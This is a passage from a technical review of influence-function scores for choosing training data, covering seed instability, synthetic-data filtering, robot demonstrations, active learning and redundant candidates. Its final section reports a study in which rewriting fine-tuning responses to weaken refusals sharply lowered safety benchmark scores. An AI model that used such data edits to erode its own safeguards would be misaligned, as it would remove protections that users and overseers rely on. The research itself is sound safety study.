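It does make a single-point test harder. Each removal took out 256 blocks, so if their effects are roughly independent, one block has an effect about 16 times smaller. At the last stage that is about $4\times10^{-7}$, which is too small to detect because the researchers could measure the loss only to about $10^{-6}$. At the first stage it is about $1.7\times10^{-5}$, which they could have measured. Fixing the seed removes the need for repeated runs, but single-point tests would still require more precise arithmetic or an earlier stage of training.

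The accurate rankings held only for one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Someone who scores candidates on one run, then trains a new model with another seed, would gain almost nothing from the ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds to predict the average effect, but this could take many runs. If each run's scores consist of a shared signal plus independent noise, and two runs have a correlation of 0.08, averaging about 50 runs would give a correlation of 0.9 with the long-run average.

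Results for whole types of data were more stable. In most of the stretches, worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts each took up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and this pattern recurred across runs. After eight epochs of training without any worked examples, the model had not learned the task and got none of 200 answers right, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed instead. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test. Because worked examples were overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, a candidate of this type will probably have a large effect, but its type doesn't indicate whether that effect will be helpful or harmful.

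### GPT-2 models retrained without one property

Exact unrolling still requires too much computation for many separate queries on a large corpus, so studies of language models mostly rely on approximate curvature. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores find the data from which a model learned something specific. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). For each property of interest, they trained one model on the full corpus and another without the sentences that had that property.

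One property was the use of reflexive pronouns. The full model should assign a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself", and the model trained without reflexives should not. If both hold, the removed sentences are the likely source of the ability. The researchers tested three other grammatical patterns and facts such as which city is the capital of Poland in the same way. They then checked whether influence scores ranked the sentences with the property highly.

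Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with the gradient dot product and with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. On average, the highly ranked sentences were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did varied with the property, model size and method. EK-FAC's extra correction didn't clearly improve on K-FAC in their experiments, so they left it out. Hong and colleagues found otherwise, but the two studies measured different things, and Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients.

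The retraining in this study shows where an ability came from, but not how much each sentence changes the loss. A sentence without the property may still help the model through a related construction. The researchers also scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones would not dominate the ranking. This may help retrieval, but it discards information about the size of an effect and can change the order of the candidates.

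The same design could test additions. The model trained without a property would be the base model, and the removed sentences would be the unseen candidates. Researchers could use that model to score the sentences, add random groups of them to its training data, retrain, and compare the predicted loss changes with the actual ones. The two existing models for each property would provide only one comparison, and they were trained on the data in different orders, although they share their initial weights. Each further group would need its own training run, preferably with the base model's data order.

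## What happens when new data are chosen by the score

Nobody appears to have published a test that adds unseen candidates one at a time, retrains after each addition, and correlates the measured effects with the add-one-in scores. The nearest single-point results, such as the correlation of 0.397 on GPT2-small, come from removing training points. More studies use scores to choose new data, train on the chosen data and report the final accuracy. These experiments add unseen points, but each reported accuracy reflects the combined effect of hundreds or thousands of them.

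### The nearest thing to a direct test

Two studies of language models report Spearman correlations that are easy to mistake for a test of single candidates. *Simfluence* (2023) and Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, both fit a simulator to records of past training runs. The simulator predicts how the loss on a test example changes with each batch. In its simplest form the prediction is

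$$L_t=\alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1}+\beta(c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and each example in it contributes to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Simfluence* learns these contributions separately for every training example, so it can't score an example that is missing from the recorded runs. Chai and colleagues compute them from the text of the example, which allows their simulator to score new ones.

On five held-out runs per task, the simulator had average Spearman correlations of 0.860, 0.900 and 0.981 for models with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products along the run, had 0.421, 0.451 and 0.707. But these correlations measure how well each method ranks test examples by their final loss, and an example that starts with a high loss will often end with one, whatever the training data. On a translation task, even plain gradient dot products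 reached at least 0.96 for all three models. A simulator could therefore do well on this measure and still rank candidate training points badly. Testing it on candidates would mean simulating a run with and without each one, then comparing the predicted difference in loss with the difference between two real runs.

*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) does consider additions, but it approximates the retraining itself. The method stores the parameters and gradients from every step of the original run. It then repeats the run with the new points, computing their gradients exactly and using the curvature seen in recent steps to estimate how the old data's gradient has changed. For strongly convex losses, the paper proves that the error in the parameters shrinks faster than $r/n$, where $r$ is the number of points added or removed. The method was up to 6.5 times faster than full retraining.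 The experiments measured the distance from the retrained parameters and the final accuracy, but not a correlation across candidates. One added point moves the parameters by roughly $1/n$, and the error shrinks faster than that, so the method could provide a faster retraining reference for regression models, although every candidate would still need its own run.

### Filtering synthetic questions

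Yang and colleagues used the add-one-in score to clean up machine-written training data for commonsense reasoning. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write multiple-choice questions. Their filter discarded every question with a positive score, and they trained another language model, RoBERTa, on what remained. On the medium-sized version of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the filter did well:

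| Synthetic questions used | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 127,478 | 71.7% |
| Filtered by score | 127,478 | 74.4% |
| Chosen for varied vocabulary | 127,478 | 73.0% |
| Whole pool | 380,700 | 73.1% |

Yang and colleagues don't state whether this accuracy comes from the validation set or the test set. If it comes from the validation set, the filter had already used the same questions to compute its scores. On test sets, the advantage over a random sample of equal size was small or absent:

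| Test set | Random sample | Filtered by score |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| CODAH | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| HellaSwag, 2,000 training examples | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| SNLI, 3,000 training examples | 89.0 | 88.7 |

When the researchers replaced some words in the CommonsenseQA questions with synonyms, the filter scored 71.0 and the random sample scored 72.1. They ran each experiment ten times and kept the model with the best validation performance, so the tables don't show how much the results vary between runs. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

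The training procedure also differed from the one behind the score, which estimates the effect of adding a question to the original training set. Yang and colleagues trained on the synthetic questions first and the human-written ones afterwards, to limit the damage from bad questions. On the large version of WinoGrande, this order raised accuracy by 1.8 points over training without synthetic data. Mixing the two sets, which is much closer to the procedure behind the score, gave no gain.

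For SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they suggest that the filter skewed the mix of labels. Each discarded example may have looked harmful by itself, but discarding more examples with one label than another changes the balance of the whole set, which a score computed for one point at a time can't reflect.

### Choosing robot demonstrations

Agia and colleagues applied add-one-in scores to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They wanted to predict how a demonstration would affect the robot's success rate, which validation loss may not reflect. They therefore ran the trained robot many times and weighted its actions $+1$ in successful runs and $-1$ in failed ones. A demonstration scores highly if training on it should make the actions from successful runs more likely and those from failed runs less likely. Their method, CUPID, then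 adds the $k$ new demonstrations with the highest scores.

Agia and colleagues had to change the formula before it worked for the robot's controller, a diffusion model that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They found that scores based on the gradient of the model's training loss rarely identified relevant demonstrations. They replaced the loss with the squared size of the network's output, which had agreed better with leave-one-out retraining in earlier work. The score used to choose the data was therefore a modified version of the add-one-in score.

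The gains on a real robot arm were large. In one task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, and the demonstrations showed the box being slid 80 times and picked up and moved 40 times. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original controller failed every time, but controllers trained on the data CUPID chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the 95% interval for 84% is about 64% to 95%. In a rope-tying task, the success rate rose by an average of 38% across two uses of CUPID, removing old demonstrations and selecting new ones. The easiest simulated task left no room for improvement because the original controller already succeeded every time.

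### Candidates without labels

Robot demonstrations and synthetic questions come with labels, but in active learning the label arrives only after someone has paid for it. A natural substitute is to average the candidate's gradient over the labels the current model considers likely. For the usual classification loss, this makes every score zero. In a binary classifier that gives the label 1 a probability of $p$, the gradient with respect to the model's output is $p-y$. If the assumed probability of a 1 is $q$, the average gradient is

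$$q(p-1)+(1-q)p=p-q,$$

which vanishes when $q=p$. A model's own guesses can't tell it on average which way to move.

Yao and colleagues therefore take $q$ from a separate ensemble of networks, each trained on a different part of the labelled data. They use the same ensemble to predict missing labels in the target data. The score then depends on the difference between the ensemble's prediction and the model's. Suppose $p=0.6$ and the true probability is 0.7. A perfect ensemble gives an average gradient of $-0.1$, but an ensemble that predicts 0.5 gives $+0.1$, which reverses the sign of the score. Even a perfect ensemble predicts only the average gradient. The actual label is either 1, with a gradient of $-0.4$, or 0, with a gradient of $+0.6$, so the effect of adding the labelled point can have the opposite sign from the score.

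A simulation by Yao and colleagues shows how much the guesses matter. They repeatedly picked one point from a large pool, added its label and refitted a logistic regression with 20 features. Over 200 repetitions, accuracy rose fastest when the score used the true difference between the model and the process that generated the labels. It rose almost as fast with scores based on the ensemble. Scores that left out the difference gave slower gains, but were still better than random choice.

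The paper compared its method, GOIMDA, on MNIST with random choice and with BALD, which looks for examples on which slightly different versions of a network disagree. The table gives the median number of labels needed over four trials.

| Target accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

GOIMDA clearly beat random choice, but its advantage over BALD appeared mainly at high accuracy. On film reviews, GOIMDA and BALD performed about equally. The comparison with random choice is cleaner because BALD's network had extra dropout layers. Like the kernel experiment of Mohamadi and colleagues, this experiment measures how good the model becomes, not how well each score predicted a loss change.

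Wrong labels can also reduce accuracy more than a poor choice of questions. When Yang and colleagues gave their synthetic WinoGrande questions random labels, validation accuracy fell to 66.8%, from 75.9% without synthetic data. Accuracy was 77.7% with labels from a trained model and 76.2% with labels from the question generator. On CommonsenseQA, however, the generator's labels worked slightly better than the model's.

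### Two identical candidates

Adding up the scores of several candidates ignores any overlap between them. Suppose a model predicts one number for category A and another for category B, each the average of that category's two training examples, and both averages are 0. The validation set has one example from each category, both with the value 6, and the validation loss is 18. The pool contains two identical candidates from A with the value 6, and one from B with the value 5.

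| Added | Sum of scores | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One A | −9 | −5 |
| One B | −7.5 | −4.3 |
| Both A | −18 | −6.75 |
| One A and one B | −16.5 | −9.3 |

The scores rank the single candidates correctly but lead us to the wrong pair. The second copy of A lowers the loss by only 1.75, because the first has already moved A's average towards 6. Even if we replaced each score with the true add-one-in effect, the effects for the two copies would sum to $-10$, still better than the mixed pair's $-9.3$.

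One remedy is to refit the model after every choice, as GOIMDA does. Once one copy of A is in the training set, the other copy's score shrinks from $-9$ to $-2.7$ while B's stays at $-7.5$, so B is chosen next. This requires a training run for every label. Yao and colleagues warn that choosing a batch of high-scoring points without refitting can reduce performance, because the points may be redundant. Agia and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in CUPID, which ranks all demonstrations once and takes the top $k$.

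*Model-specific Data Subsampling with Influence Functions* (2020) bounds the error from predicting a loss change by adding up scores. Under the paper's assumptions, when $m$ points are added to a training set of $M$, this error is at most a constant times $\big(m/(M+m)\big)^2$. The bound is reassuring when ten points are added to a million, but much weaker for CUPID's simulated tasks. Those started with about 100 demonstrations, so if 50 were added, a third of the enlarged set would be new.

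Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, study the same problem for a more elaborate score. Data Shapley averages a point's contribution over every possible subset of the other data, so each point's value accounts for interactions. But selecting the points with the highest values can still produce duplicates, or examples from a single class, and do no better than random choice. Identical points get identical values, so summing the values counts a duplicate in full even though it adds less once the first copy has been selected.

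Their solution keeps a separate value for each validation example. For each one, they add up the values of the chosen points and apply a function that flattens out as the total grows, then combine the results. The same approach would work with add-one-in scores. In the example above, each copy of A has a predicted benefit of 18 for A's validation example, and B has a predicted benefit of 15 for its own. With a square root as the flattening function, the two copies of A get $\sqrt{36}=6$ and the mixed pair gets $\sqrt{18}+\sqrt{15}\approx8.1$, so the mixed pair scores higher. The method of Tian and colleagues needs no retraining between choices, but someone has to choose how quickly the function flattens.

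The multiplying factor in *Simfluence* also captures diminishing returns. If an example halves the loss, a second copy removes only half as much as the first. Versions of the simulator that used only multiplication or only addition predicted training runs less accurately than the full version in nearly all settings.

### Scores go out of date

A candidate's score can change even if no similar points are added to the training set. In the arithmetic mean example from the first section, the training examples average 10, the validation example is 14, and a candidate of 20 has a score of $-10$. Suppose other points are added until the training set has 40 points that average 14. The model then predicts the validation example exactly, so adding the candidate would raise the loss by about 0.01, but someone selecting by the old score would still add it.

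Most effects shrink as the training set grows, but at different rates. When the model is an average, a candidate's effect on the validation loss is, to first order, proportional to its distance from the current average times the gap between that average and the validation target, divided by $n$. If the gap comes only from random variation in the training data, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the effect shrinks like $1/n^{3/2}$. If the gap comes from a lasting bias, such as a faulty measuring instrument, it stays the same, so the effect shrinks like $1/n$.

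The order of two candidates can therefore reverse as the training set grows. Suppose one candidate reduces random error, another corrects a lasting bias, and the first is worth five times as much in a small training set. When the training set becomes 100 times larger, the value of the first falls by a factor of about 1,000 and the value of the second by a factor of 100, so the first is now worth about half as much as the second. This means scores from a small pilot model may rank the wrong kind of data higher for a much larger training run.

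Anyone who adds data in batches can check whether retraining has changed the ranking. After retraining on the first batch, they can score the remaining candidates again and compute the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores. A low correlation means the old ranking is unsafe for choosing the next batch, though some of the change may come from a new random seed. A high correlation doesn't show that either ranking matches the true effects.

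### What a gain in accuracy shows

A score that predicts little about any one candidate can still reliably beat random choice when it selects many. Suppose scores and true effects are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.1, which means the score ranks only 53% of pairs correctly. Suppose also that we select the 1,000 best-scoring candidates from a pool of 3,000, about the same fraction that Yang and colleagues kept in their WinoGrande comparison. If effects add up, the total benefit exceeds that of an average random sample by about 109 times the standard deviation of a single effect. The totals of random samples have a standard deviation of only about 26 in the same units, so the selected set almost always beats a random one.

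Sometimes a score only has to distinguish between types of example. In the box-tucking task, suppose each of the 40 pick-up demonstrations is more useful than any of the 80 sliding ones. If a score ranks every pick-up demonstration above every sliding one, but orders each type at random, its top 40 will be the 40 most useful demonstrations. Its Spearman correlation would be about 0.67 across all 120 demonstrations and zero within each type.

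CUPID's results fit this explanation. Agia and colleagues used the data chosen for their small controllers to fine-tune $\pi_0$, a much larger robot model, and its success rate improved too. They attribute this to the selection reflecting properties of the demonstrations themselves, such as clumsy movements or an unreliable strategy. The result is useful because scoring with a small model takes less computation. It also means the gain doesn't depend on predicting how the small controller would respond to each demonstration.

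*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a strong positive correlation between the average influence score of a synthetic dataset and the accuracy of a language model trained on it. The score adds up gradient similarities from several stages of training and doesn't use the Hessian. Averaging over a dataset cancels many errors in individual scores, so this result supports using the scores to compare sources of data but doesn't show whether they can rank two examples from the same source. Fan and colleagues then rewarded a model for writing instructions that led to high-scoring examples, which also requires comparing sources more than single examples.

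The absence of a gain is also only weak evidence that the scores are inaccurate. Accurate scores can fail to help if the chosen points overlap, as the two copies of A did, or if the mix of labels is skewed or the training order changes. A comparison with random choice shows whether the whole procedure works in that setting, with all these errors included, which is what matters to someone who only wants a better model. But the comparison needs random samples of the same size and several training seeds, and it can't replace a test that adds candidates one at a time.

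### A new response needs a new score

People who find a high-scoring example may want to write more like it or edit it before use, but the score applies only to the original example. In the binary classifier with $p=0.6$, switching a candidate's label from 1 to 0 with the same input changes the gradient from $-0.4$ to $+0.6$. The score therefore reverses sign and becomes 1.5 times as large in magnitude.

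In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on four language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, so they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence score and picked the top and bottom 2.5%. They deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

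Doubling an example's weight is the same as adding an exact copy, so this experiment partly tests additions, but only of points already in the training set. Deleting and doubling examples had unstable effects, some of them opposite to the prediction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the same examples had much larger and more lasting effects. The model declined to answer more often when the rewritten responses declined, and less often when they answered.

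Luo and colleagues also recalculated the scores after rewriting the responses so that they declined. Examples whose original scores implied that they discouraged the behaviour now had positive scores, meaning that they should encourage it. So the formula can reflect new content if it is applied to the new gradient, but a score computed before the rewrite can't predict the new response's effect.

The advantage of choosing examples by influence also depended on the rewrite and on the benchmark. In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.792 on one safety benchmark. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. Rewriting responses to weaken refusal instead lowered the score to 0.334 with the supposedly helpful examples and 0.346 with random ones, so choosing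 by influence made almost no difference. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the same kind of rewrite lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 with the supposedly helpful examples, but only to 0.631 with random ones.
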